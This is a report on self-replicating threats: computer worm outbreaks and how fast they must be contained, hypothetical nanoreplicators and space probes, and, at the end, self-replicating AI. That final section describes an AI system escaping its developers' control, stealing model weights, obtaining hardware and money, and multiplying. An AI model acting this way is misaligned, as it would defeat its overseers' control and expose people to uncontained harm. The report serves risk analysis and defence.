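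The flaw a worm exploits determines which machines it can infect. A machine is vulnerable if it runs the flawed software, its owner hasn't installed the patch, and the worm's messages can reach it. A worm that exploits a flaw in web server software can't infect a laptop that doesn't run that software, however many times it attacks. So the attacker sets N, the number of reachable targets, by choosing the flaw, and N shrinks as owners install the patch.

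The simplest worms probe internet addresses at random. The version of the internet's addressing system that these worms use has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If each infected machine probes r addresses per second, it reaches vulnerable machines at the rate

β = r × N / 2^32

per second. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), put this rate into the SIR model without the recovery term, since hardly anyone cleans up a machine in the first hours of an outbreak. The infected fraction i then grows as

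di/dt = β i (1 − i)

A worm's speed depends only on the product of r and N, so one that can infect a tenth as many machines spreads just as fast if it probes ten times as quickly.

Most random probes are wasted. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, about one probe in 12,000 reaches one of them. Li and Knickerbocker point out that the failed probes also make a worm easy to detect, because they produce a recognizable pattern of traffic. An attacker can avoid this waste by preparing a list of targets in advance, which makes the worm faster but doesn't make any more machines vulnerable. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) described such worms in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, and rough estimates suggested that a worm with a list could infect as many machines in a few minutes as earlier worms had in half a day.

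### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into Unix computers through flaws in their network services and by guessing passwords. It infected several thousand machines. The usual figure of 6,000, about a tenth of the internet, was a rough guess made at the time. Morris seems to have wanted the program to spread quietly. Each copy checked whether the machine already had one, but one time in seven it stayed regardless, so that administrators couldn't block it by making a machine falsely report that it was already infected. Machines collected more and more copies until they were too slow to use.

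Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. By mistake, every copy of the first version generated the same list of "random" addresses, so new copies kept probing machines that others had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. A corrected version appeared on July 19 and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, at up to 2,000 per minute. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and kc claffy counted the infections by recording the probes that arrived at a block of about 16 million unused addresses, which nobody had a legitimate reason to contact. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at the end of that day, but by then few vulnerable machines were left. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks.

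Slammer appeared in January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into a single small message that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. By contrast, Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. In Slammer's first minute, the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red.

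At that rate, Slammer would have grown from one machine to 75,000 in about two and a half minutes. But its copies soon filled the network links they shared, and infecting another machine behind a full link added no probes. Growth slowed, although the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It had no destructive payload, but its traffic put thousands of cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call center near Seattle.

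Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red but infected only about a fifth as many machines, because fewer machines had the flaw it exploited.

### How fast containment has to be

Nobody could have responded to Slammer by hand. Moore and colleagues had already studied how quickly an automatic defense would need to act, whatever technology it used. They considered only containment, which means blocking a worm's messages in the network, because they expected that widely used software would always have flaws, and patches took days to write and test.

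The researchers simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second from each infected one. Luck in the first few infections greatly affected how far the worm spread. After four hours, the average outbreak had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines, but one in twenty had infected more than about 80%. The researchers therefore ran each setup at least 100 times and judged it by the outbreak at the 95th percentile. They measured infections after 24 hours, the minimum time they assumed specialists would need to start cleaning up.

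They compared two ways of blocking the worm. With blacklisting, machines ignore all traffic from any address known to be infected. With content filtering, the network recognizes the worm's code and drops every message that contains it. At first they assumed that every machine took part and received warnings at the same moment. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, and content filtering within two hours of the start of the outbreak.

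By the formula for β, an infected machine sending 10 probes per second reaches a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. If the defense cuts the infected machine off sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R is below 1. Content filtering can react more slowly because one description of the worm blocks every copy, but it loses this advantage if each copy looks different.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to respond. At 100 probes per second, blacklisting had to take effect within about 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, content filtering had to take effect within 2 minutes. By the same reasoning, blacklisting would have to take effect within about 12 seconds against a worm that doubles as fast as Slammer.

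Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They built a map of the internet from its 11,582 independently run networks and placed on it 338,652 of the computers that Code Red had infected. They kept the two-hour reaction time, which was fast enough when everyone took part.

| Who filters the worm's messages | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Customers in 75% of networks | over 25% |
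| The 20 largest internet providers | less than half |
| The 40 largest internet providers | under 5% |

A few large providers could block more of the paths between vulnerable machines than thousands of customers could, because large providers carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest alone could block nearly 90% of these paths.

But even the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, couldn't contain a worm that sent 100 probes per second. It infected 18% of vulnerable machines in a day, however quickly they reacted. This is because each infected machine would reach roughly 680 vulnerable machines a day without filters. If 0.3% of those attempts get through, it still reaches about two, so R stays above 1 unless someone cleans up the machine within half a day.

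### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most damaging worms of 2017, relied on EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed by 2012 and used for espionage for at least five years. EternalBlue exploited an old file-sharing service in Windows. GovAI cites an estimate that about 400 million machines were vulnerable before Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. WannaCry appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on June 27, 105 days after it.

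WannaCry, which came from North Korea, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It probed the victim's local network and random internet addresses, and infected about 230,000 machines, less than 0.1% of the 400 million. Many owners had already installed the patch, and many of the remaining machines were behind firewalls that blocked random probes.

The worm also contained a kill switch. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it, without knowing what this would do. Seven hours after the attack began, the worm had stopped encrypting new machines. The code contained so many mistakes that Hutchins has suggested WannaCry escaped before its makers had finished it.

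NotPetya began with a hacked update to M.E.Doc, accounting software used by 80% of Ukrainian firms. Once inside a company, it used EternalBlue and a second leaked tool to infect unpatched machines. It also copied passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a company whose other computers were all patched. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it damaged the records a computer needs to start up and find its files, so most victims couldn't have recovered their data by paying.

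Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya didn't search the internet for victims. The damage still spread beyond Ukraine because many foreign companies had Ukrainian offices on their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered a vital directory of its users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before the worm could reach it.

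| Worm | Machines infected | What ended its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | several thousand | administrators disconnected and repaired machines |
| Code Red, 2001 | about 360,000 | few targets left, then a programmed stop |
| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | few targets left |
| WannaCry, 2017 | about 230,000 | kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | about 670,000 | confined to the networks it had entered |

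Only Code Red and Slammer came close to infecting every machine they could reach. The number of vulnerable machines is just an upper limit on how many a worm will infect, because a mistake in the worm's code or a defender's lucky guess can end the outbreak much earlier.

### What the damage figures are worth

Estimates of what worms cost are much less reliable than counts of infected machines. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for Code Red and its later variants from the consultancy Computer Economics. Webster (2009), in *Conficker’s estimated economic cost*, reports $9.1 billion for the Conficker worm, but only about $200 million assuming it infected 200,000 machines. Dividing such estimates by the number of infected machines is a simple way to check them.

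| Worm | Estimated damage | Source of the estimate | Damage per infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | $8.8 billion | mi2g | $176 |
| Conficker | $200 million | reported by Webster | $1,000 |
| WannaCry | $1 billion | GovAI | $4,300 |
| Code Red | $2.6 billion | Computer Economics | $7,200 |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | GovAI | $15,000 |
| MyDoom | $22.6 billion | mi2g | $45,000 |
| MyDoom | $67 billion | Johansmeyer's dataset | $134,000 |

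MyDoom sent email and directed traffic at a few websites but didn't destroy data, so it can hardly have cost $45,000 per machine, let alone $134,000, when ILOVEYOU, which corrupted files, cost $176 per machine. The MyDoom figures are hard to believe even if the count of 500,000 machines is several times too low. mi2g was a British security firm. The dataset comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who collected published estimates and doubts many of them. GovAI rejects the largest figures because nobody can check how their sources arrived at them, and some sources may have gained from exaggeration.

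The NotPetya figure has better support. The White House put the damage at $10 billion, and several companies reported their own losses, including about $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at Maersk. The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated that customers of the directly hit firms lost about $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much as those firms themselves. Adding up the losses of infected companies would therefore miss most of the harm. For WannaCry, the British government estimated the cost to the health service in England at £92 million, mostly for repairing and restoring computer systems afterwards.

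The attackers' costs are even less certain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude, so a cost ratio based on them could be wrong by a factor of a million.

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson tried to estimate the damage from the worst worm they considered plausible. According to Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, they wanted to help society judge how much to invest against the threat. Their scenario rests on these assumptions:

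- The attacker is a state, or has similar resources, and knows of a flaw that nobody has patched.
- The flaw is in a service that most Windows machines run by default. Weaver and Paxson chose file sharing, the service that EternalBlue exploited 13 years later.
- The worm spreads too fast for people to intervene, and has other ways of getting past company firewalls.
- The payload erases data and makes some machines unusable by overwriting the built-in software they need to start.
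- The cost includes repairs, lost working time, lost data and replacement hardware in the United States, but not knock-on effects such as power failures.

The result was at least $50 billion in direct damage. At $1,000 per machine, that would mean 50 million wrecked computers.

*Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to a network operators' mailing list that June, gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion and questions whether a worm would add that much to existing costs. Some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, so companies might have included that work in their budgets. This is a fair reason not to count the full cost of every repair as worm damage. But reinstalling Windows doesn't bring back lost files, and a company that can rebuild 20 machines a week can't suddenly rebuild 20,000.

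Experience since then suggests $50 billion was about the right order of magnitude. NotPetya did about a fifth of that damage even though its makers had limited how it spread. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage worldwide. Both estimates assume that an attacker gets almost everything right, which no worm's author has yet done.

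### Why large worms became rarer

Johansmeyer's dataset counts a worm as major if it hit a significant number of companies and some public source put the damage above $800 million. It includes 13 such worms from 1999 to 2004, two from 2005 to 2016, two in 2017 and none from 2018 to 2023. Only four of the 17 were designed to damage data. The test for inclusion is weak, because later worms would be less likely to qualify if commentators became more careful over time. The decline is probably real, though, because independent counts show that many of the early worms infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines, and such outbreaks later became rare.

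GovAI attributes much of the decline to better defenses. Most of the early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was stopping more than 90% of unwanted mail by 2004. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003 and changed the default patch settings of Windows XP a year later. A free update in 2004 turned on the Windows firewall by default, which blocked many of the unsolicited messages that worms like Slammer relied on.

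In 2003, Moore and colleagues doubted that prevention alone would be enough, and thought that automatic patching across hundreds of thousands of organizations would need more trust and coordination than existed. Microsoft later largely solved that problem for its own users by changing a default setting. Nobody built the internet-wide filtering system that the simulations had tested.

The leak of EternalBlue is some evidence that attackers had lacked the means to release worms rather than the desire. After eight years without a major new worm, two appeared within 11 weeks of the leak. GovAI concludes that the main obstacle is getting what it calls an elite exploit. This is a tool that works on more than 10 million systems and remotely gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers over a machine, without any action by the user. Finding one is much harder than writing the rest of the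 worm.

But both worms came from governments, although any hobbyist could have downloaded the same tool. Hobbyists may have had too little time, since WannaCry set off a rush to patch after only four weeks. Other people with the skill to use the tool may also have preferred not to release a worm. Before WannaCry, one criminal group was already using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The group attacked machines from its own servers instead of making the program self-spreading, and Adylkuzz closed the vulnerability on each machine to keep other attackers out.

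Criminals have reasons to prefer tools they can control. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per infected machine. North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another. Faulty payment code partly explains WannaCry's poor earnings, but collecting ransoms from hundreds of thousands of small victims would be difficult in any case. A worm can also hit the country that shelters its makers. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline, which did not involve a worm, caused a diplomatic incident.

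Nobody knows how firm this preference is. GovAI asked how likely it was that at least one experienced hacking team of about ten people would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. GovAI's own estimate was 4%. The median estimate was 60% among cybersecurity experts and 90% among forecasters with strong records. Only four experts answered, so the gap between experts and forecasters means little, but the estimates vary far too widely to justify relying on criminals' restraint.

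Governments have another reason not to release worms. Spies can use a secret exploit for years, as they did with EternalBlue, but a worm reveals it within hours. By 2022, Russia had not released another worm like NotPetya, even after invading Ukraine, perhaps partly because NotPetya had damaged Russian companies.

Better defenses probably explain most of the decline among hobbyists, who had released worms when it was easy, often to show off or cause disruption. Among criminals and governments, the preference for control seems at least as important as better defenses. If so, hobbyists would be the main group to return if worms became easier to release, and they have the least reason to limit a worm.

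AI may be lowering that cost. When GovAI asked respondents to imagine that AI models let a quarter of individual professional hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of work, the median expert's estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In the survey, run between July 2025 and January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. GovAI now thinks both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since proved far better at writing exploits. Defenders can also use such models to find and patch flaws first, and it's unclear which side will gain more.

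### Worms in software registries

Large worms returned in 2025, this time infecting software packages rather than exploiting a flaw in Windows. Packages are pieces of code that people publish in public registries, and programmers build software largely from them. The largest registry is npm, which serves the JavaScript programming language. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages.

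When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as new versions. Anyone who installed those versions could be infected. A second version of the worm spread to about 800 packages in November and posted stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public code repositories. If it could neither steal secrets nor find a way to spread, it tried to delete the user's files. In March 2026, attackers who had compromised Trivy, a popular security scanner, used stolen publishing keys to release another npm worm, CanisterWorm.

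These worms used developers' permission to publish packages, so no patch could remove the weakness. Their vulnerable population was developers who installed an infected package while a usable publishing key was on their machine. These developers are few compared with Windows users, but some maintain packages that millions of computers download automatically. Those maintainers are hubs in the earlier sense, easy to reach and able to infect many others. Automatic updates had done much to stop the older worms, but they helped these worms spread because many projects install the newest version of a package as soon as it appears.

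However, every copy had to pass through the npm registry, so its operator, GitHub, could delete an infected package for everyone at once, whereas Code Red's victims had to repair 360,000 machines one by one. GitHub also made publishing harder to hijack. In December 2025, for example, it withdrew an older type of key that could remain valid indefinitely.

Removing the packages stopped the spread, but attackers could still use the stolen secrets. In December 2025, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of the cryptocurrency app Trust Wallet, and the company said the thieves had probably gained access with keys exposed in the November outbreak.

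## Self-replicating machines

Nobody has come close to building a machine that, like a living cell, gathers raw materials from its surroundings and turns them into a complete working copy of itself. Researchers therefore have to rely on designs and calculations, because there are no outbreaks to learn from, as there are for pathogens and computer worms.

### How a machine could copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a scheme for a self-copying machine in the late 1940s, and his full account appeared in 1966, after his death. One version is a robot with at least one arm that builds a copy of itself from a "sea of parts" around it. Kurzweil calls this version a "kinematic constructor" in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*.

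The difficulty is that the copy also needs instructions, or it can't make further copies. Instructions for the whole machine would seem to need a description of themselves, which would need a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this with four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without interpreting them
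- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a tape with instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape

The constructor follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same. Cells work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann described the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

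A mistake in copying the tape passes to all later generations, so these machines could change over time, as pathogens do.

### Drexler's example

Von Neumann's scheme shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it doesn't tell us how fast it could be. The engineer Eric Drexler gave a figure in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce. He imagined a replicator smaller than a cell, made of a billion atoms. If it puts a million atoms in place every second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours the number of replicators doubles 36 times, so one becomes

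2^36 ≈ 69 billion

and in less than a day they weigh a ton.

The replicators float in a bottle that already contains the right chemicals and fuel. Every copy works, starts building at once and never has to search for anything. Drexler pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before the replicators outweighed the Earth. The result also depends heavily on the copying time. If each copy took 10,000 seconds instead of 1,000, there would be eight replicators after ten hours.

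Drexler's larger worry was a replicator that could survive in the natural environment. He warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that people soon called gray goo. Joy's 2000 essay brought the scenario to a wide audience.

### What would limit the speed

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume all living things. Living matter would suit them because it supplies both carbon and energy. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed them down, one such machine and its copies could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours.

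The need for sulfur is one of several things that would slow replication. Published designs for self-replicating machines contain much more sulfur than living things do, and collecting enough could make each copy take 19 to 41 times as long. At the upper end, Drexler's replicator would need more than 11 hours to make its first copy.

The replicators also have to travel, and on winds of about 10 meters per second, machines released in one place would take about a month to cover the Earth. With a million evenly spaced release sites, they would take about 40 minutes. An attacker can spread the machines faster by adding release sites, but has to pay for a hundred times as many to spread them ten times as fast.

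The strictest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, as much as burning five kilograms of wood. The Earth can lose extra heat to space only by getting warmer, so the faster the replicators work, the hotter the planet becomes. The last doubling produces half of all the replicators and most of the heat problem. The table shows the shortest time it could take without exceeding a given temperature. (In his simplified model, the Earth's average temperature starts at 8°C.)

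| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 10 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months | about 2 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months | 12 days |
| 47°C | about 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours |

An attacker thus cannot have both speed and concealment. Replicators that finish within weeks heat the planet too much to go unnoticed. Those that warm it by only 4°C, which Freitas considered roughly the smallest rise that climate scientists would notice immediately, take far longer.

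His estimate for the slower attack is 20 months, which he calls "plenty of advance warning". This estimate covers only the last doubling, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long. But his figures also imply that the last doubling releases about five times as much energy as burning the entire biosphere would. If the replicators get their energy only from what they consume, they can't release that much, and the right-hand column is closer to the truth. With both corrections, the defenders have about four months.

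Most of that time also comes late in the replicators' growth. In the case where the planet warms to 27°C, heat doesn't limit total growth until there are about 50 million tonnes of replicators. That is only 0.001% of all living matter, but it would be a lot to clean up. Local hot spots could reveal the attack earlier if someone were looking for them, so Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance by satellite.

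Replicators could avoid heat sensors by working even more slowly, over many years, but living matter would regrow in the meantime. Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year to outpace this regrowth.

### When the warning is a few hours

Defenders would have much less time in one of Freitas's scenarios. He imagined airborne replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They would take their material from the air and their energy from sunlight. Starting from a single machine, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later.

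Better sensors would add little warning time. Freitas suggested that dust monitors might detect the machines when they were a million times rarer. Because the population grows exponentially, it would become a million times larger in about ten hours at his growth rate, so the warning would lengthen only from three and a half hours to 14.

Freitas's proposed defense is a fleet of tiny flying machines that carry nets and don't copy themselves. They could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day if launched from a million sites, with 88 kilograms of machines at each. They could catch up even after the replicators had darkened the sky, because solar-powered replicators that shade one another stop growing exponentially. But the fleet would have to be ready beforehand. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allows early detection, but detection would be of little use in this one without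 the fleet.

He also gave a rule for how many defending machines it takes to stop the replicators' growth:

mass of defenders ≥ mass of replicators × (time to find and disable one replicator / time for a replicator to copy itself)

If disabling a replicator takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, a tonne of defenders can keep ten tonnes of replicators from increasing, because R falls to 1 at that ratio. The defenders don't multiply, so the number needed doubles with each doubling time that the response is delayed, and a stockpile that was large enough may be too small a day later.

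In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a 2000 mailing list post, the programmer Hal Finney welcomed the "hard numbers" in Freitas's paper but raised several concerns about it. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same list, argues that real military replicators would use more devious strategies than those Freitas considered. It also argues that the same technology would first produce better fighter aircraft and many nuclear weapons, so being able to stop gray goo wouldn't make the technology safe.

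### Whether anyone needs to build one

Joy proposed giving up the technologies that could lead to the danger. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign group ETC later demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that such bans would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defenses. Joy thought the defenses were dangerous too, since a shield made of tiny machines might attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

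Freitas wanted a much narrower ban, on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves in the physical world. Computer simulations could continue.

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, made the case for a narrow ban much stronger by arguing that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines, all fixed in place, that turn purified chemicals into products, including the parts for another factory. Production capacity could then grow exponentially, but each new factory would need an owner to install it and supply it with power and chemicals. The factory couldn't move, use natural materials or mutate, so it wouldn't be a self-replicating attack even if somebody stole it.

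If they are right, commercial development will not supply most of what a gray goo weapon needs, and an attacker would have to pay nearly the whole entry cost. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator with advanced nanotechnology, but they thought it would be very difficult and that few would have reason to try. They considered other weapons a more urgent concern. But a factory that can make almost anything would surely make a replicator easier to build, and a few people might want such a weapon precisely because nobody could control it.

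It is also unclear whether these machines are possible. *Drexler Smalley Debate* covers the dispute between Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that a mechanical arm couldn't pick up and place atoms freely, because its fingers would be too large for the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had proposed guiding reactive molecules, not picking up single atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do something similar in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Neither persuaded the other, and nobody has built such a machine to settle the question.

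### Probes that copy themselves in space

The largest replicators anyone has analyzed are spacecraft that land, build copies of themselves and send them on to other stars. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) describes the physicist Frank Tipler's 1980 argument that the number of probes would grow exponentially, so they would explore every star in the Milky Way in much less time than the galaxy has existed. Since we see no probes, Tipler concluded that no other technological civilization has ever arisen in the galaxy.

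Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilizations wouldn't build such probes. They feared that copying errors would have dangerous consequences, as *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) explains. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a related objection, that within about 150 generations the probes would consume the galaxy and then one another. It suggests preventing harmful mutations with error-correcting codes and a fixed limit on the number of generations. An attacker who built such probes could leave these safeguards out.

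*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) credits Sagan and Newman with also suggesting that some civilizations might build probes to hunt other probes. Later authors considered whether ordinary probes might mutate into hunters. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that hunters that arise on one side of the expansion couldn't catch the probes leaving on the other, because they would travel no faster than their prey and would also have to stop to make copies.

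Hunters that do reach their prey probably wouldn't wipe them out. In standard predator-prey models, the two populations rise and fall in turn because the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some assumptions of an earlier model but also concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes. Defenders already waiting at the destination could do better than the hunters in these models, which have to chase the expansion.

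*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to start an expansion far beyond the Milky Way. The plan begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which send back power for more mining. Each round of processing takes five years. The machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, and they remove most of its mass in the last four.

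The collectors then power the launch of 30-gram replicators, along with the rockets needed to slow them down. Sending them to every galaxy they could reach at their launch speed would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne replicators, as in a design Freitas published in 1980, the same launch would take about 11,400 years of that output. The energy needed for the launch therefore depends enormously on the weight of a machine that nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg support the 30-gram figure partly by noting that an acorn can weigh a gram, but this is weak support because an acorn grows in soil, air and water that already suit it.

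Their probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations could reach nearly everything. This leaves few chances for mutation. It also weakens Sagan and Newman's first reply, because a single group with enough energy could start the expansion, so the whole civilization would have to refrain.

### Raw material that nobody guards

Vaccinating a person or patching a computer protects that target and also prevents the virus or worm from using it to reproduce. A machine that copies itself using rock or seawater doesn't reproduce through its victims. Protecting them would reduce the harm but leave R unchanged, so no level of protection could reach the containment threshold.

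There is far more unguarded material than living matter. By Freitas's figures, the carbon dissolved in the oceans and trapped as methane under the seabed is roughly 50 times the carbon in living things, and the carbon in rock is about 9,000 times as much. The main obstacle is energy, because rock contains very little that a machine could use. Replicators on land would therefore need sunlight, and even if they started out evenly spread, they would take about 2.6 years to match the weight of all living things.

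Defenders would have to monitor the places where replicators might grow. The cost would depend on the area monitored, not the number of people to protect. Freitas calculated that if replicators on the seabed copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, existing instruments could detect them by the warmth of the water once there were about 20,000 tonnes worldwide. If they took ten times as long to copy themselves, the same mass would give off a tenth of the heat, and up to about 200,000 tonnes could go unnoticed.

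Monitoring matters most against an attacker who lets the machines multiply quietly and then orders them to stop copying and destroy. While the machines are multiplying, defenders have three advantages: they can prepare a large force, they can concentrate on fighting while the replicators also have to build, and breaking a complex machine is easier than making one. Freitas thought only the first would remain fully effective once the destruction began. Defenders would therefore have to act against machines that had not yet harmed anyone.

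Space has plenty of sunlight and raw material, and nobody is monitoring it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization worried about rivals would send "police probes" everywhere first. Its rivals couldn't distinguish this precaution from an attack, so each side would have a reason to move before the other. This is an extreme form of Jervis's security dilemma. Since attackers and defenders would have to launch the same kind of expansion, the ratio of their costs would be close to 1, and the outcome would depend on who started first.

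### How far existing devices are from this

Researchers have built several devices that copy themselves in part.

| Device | What it does | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel and Roger Penrose's blocks, 1950s | a linked pair makes loose blocks link in the same way | the blocks, and somebody to shake the box |
| Cornell's cube robot, 2005 | a stack of four cubes assembles another stack in minutes | finished cubes with motors and electronics, and power |
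| RepRap 3D printer, 2008 | prints roughly half of its own parts | motors, electronics, screws and assembly |
| New York University's DNA rafts, 2017 | a pattern roughly doubles in each cycle, reaching 7 million copies in 24 cycles | prepared DNA pieces, and heat and ultraviolet light in every cycle |
| Clusters of frog cells known as xenobots, 2021 | sweep loose cells into piles that become new clusters, for a few generations | loose frog cells in a dish |

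The DNA rafts grow exponentially, and the frog cells come closest to von Neumann's robot in its sea of parts. But all five depend on people to prepare the parts, and none could survive outside its laboratory or workshop. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University demonstrated robots made of magnetic bars that grow and repair themselves by adding more bars. The bars come ready-made, and the robots don't produce complete copies of themselves.

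Some designers deliberately keep self-replicating machines dependent on outside resources. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plan in which tiny robotic arms assemble more arms, doubling their number repeatedly. The book calls the system "inherently safe" because the arms need manufactured parts, outside power and signals from a computer, and stop if any of these is cut off.

Predictions of when self-replicating machines will arrive differ widely. *Slingshot Dynamics* forecasts sufficiently complex machines "in the coming centuries", while *Lotka-Volterra Models* cites a claim that small, partially self-replicating probes are feasible in the near term. The hardest parts to copy are probably computer chips, precise motors and sensors, which today come from large factories with suppliers all over the world.

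A machine that can make most of its own parts is still very different from one that can make all of them. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 and can make all of its parts except $500 worth of chips. Each copy costs one-twentieth as much as the original, but a million copies still cost $500 million. The attacker still has to pay for each additional robot, as with bombs, and defenders can stop the growth by cutting off the supply of chips.

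## AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system is software, so it can spread using computer chips that other people have already bought and connected to the internet. A self-replicating robot would have to make its own chips or get them from a factory.

The phrase "self-replicating AI" covers three things. Researchers may test whether an AI system can copy itself when asked. An attacker may release a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine. Or an AI system may escape its developers' control, obtain its own hardware and money, and multiply. Researchers have run many tests of copying on request and have built AI-driven worms in laboratories. As of late 2026, nobody had publicly documented a rogue system that sustained and multiplied itself.

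### What a copy consists of

A language model is mostly a file of weights, billions of numbers set during training. A working copy also needs a harness and software to run the weights. The harness is a program that executes the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Developers call a model with a harness an agent.

A model can't normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. But an agent with access to the folder that holds the weights can copy them and start a second instance. This works for open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, because their developers publish the weights. The weights of Claude and GPT models stay on servers that outsiders can only send requests to, so an agent that uses one of these models would have to steal the weights first.

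A model's weights are also large. At two bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes, whereas the whole Slammer worm fitted into one small message. The receiving machine needs enough memory to run the model, which usually requires an expensive graphics processor.

### Copying on request

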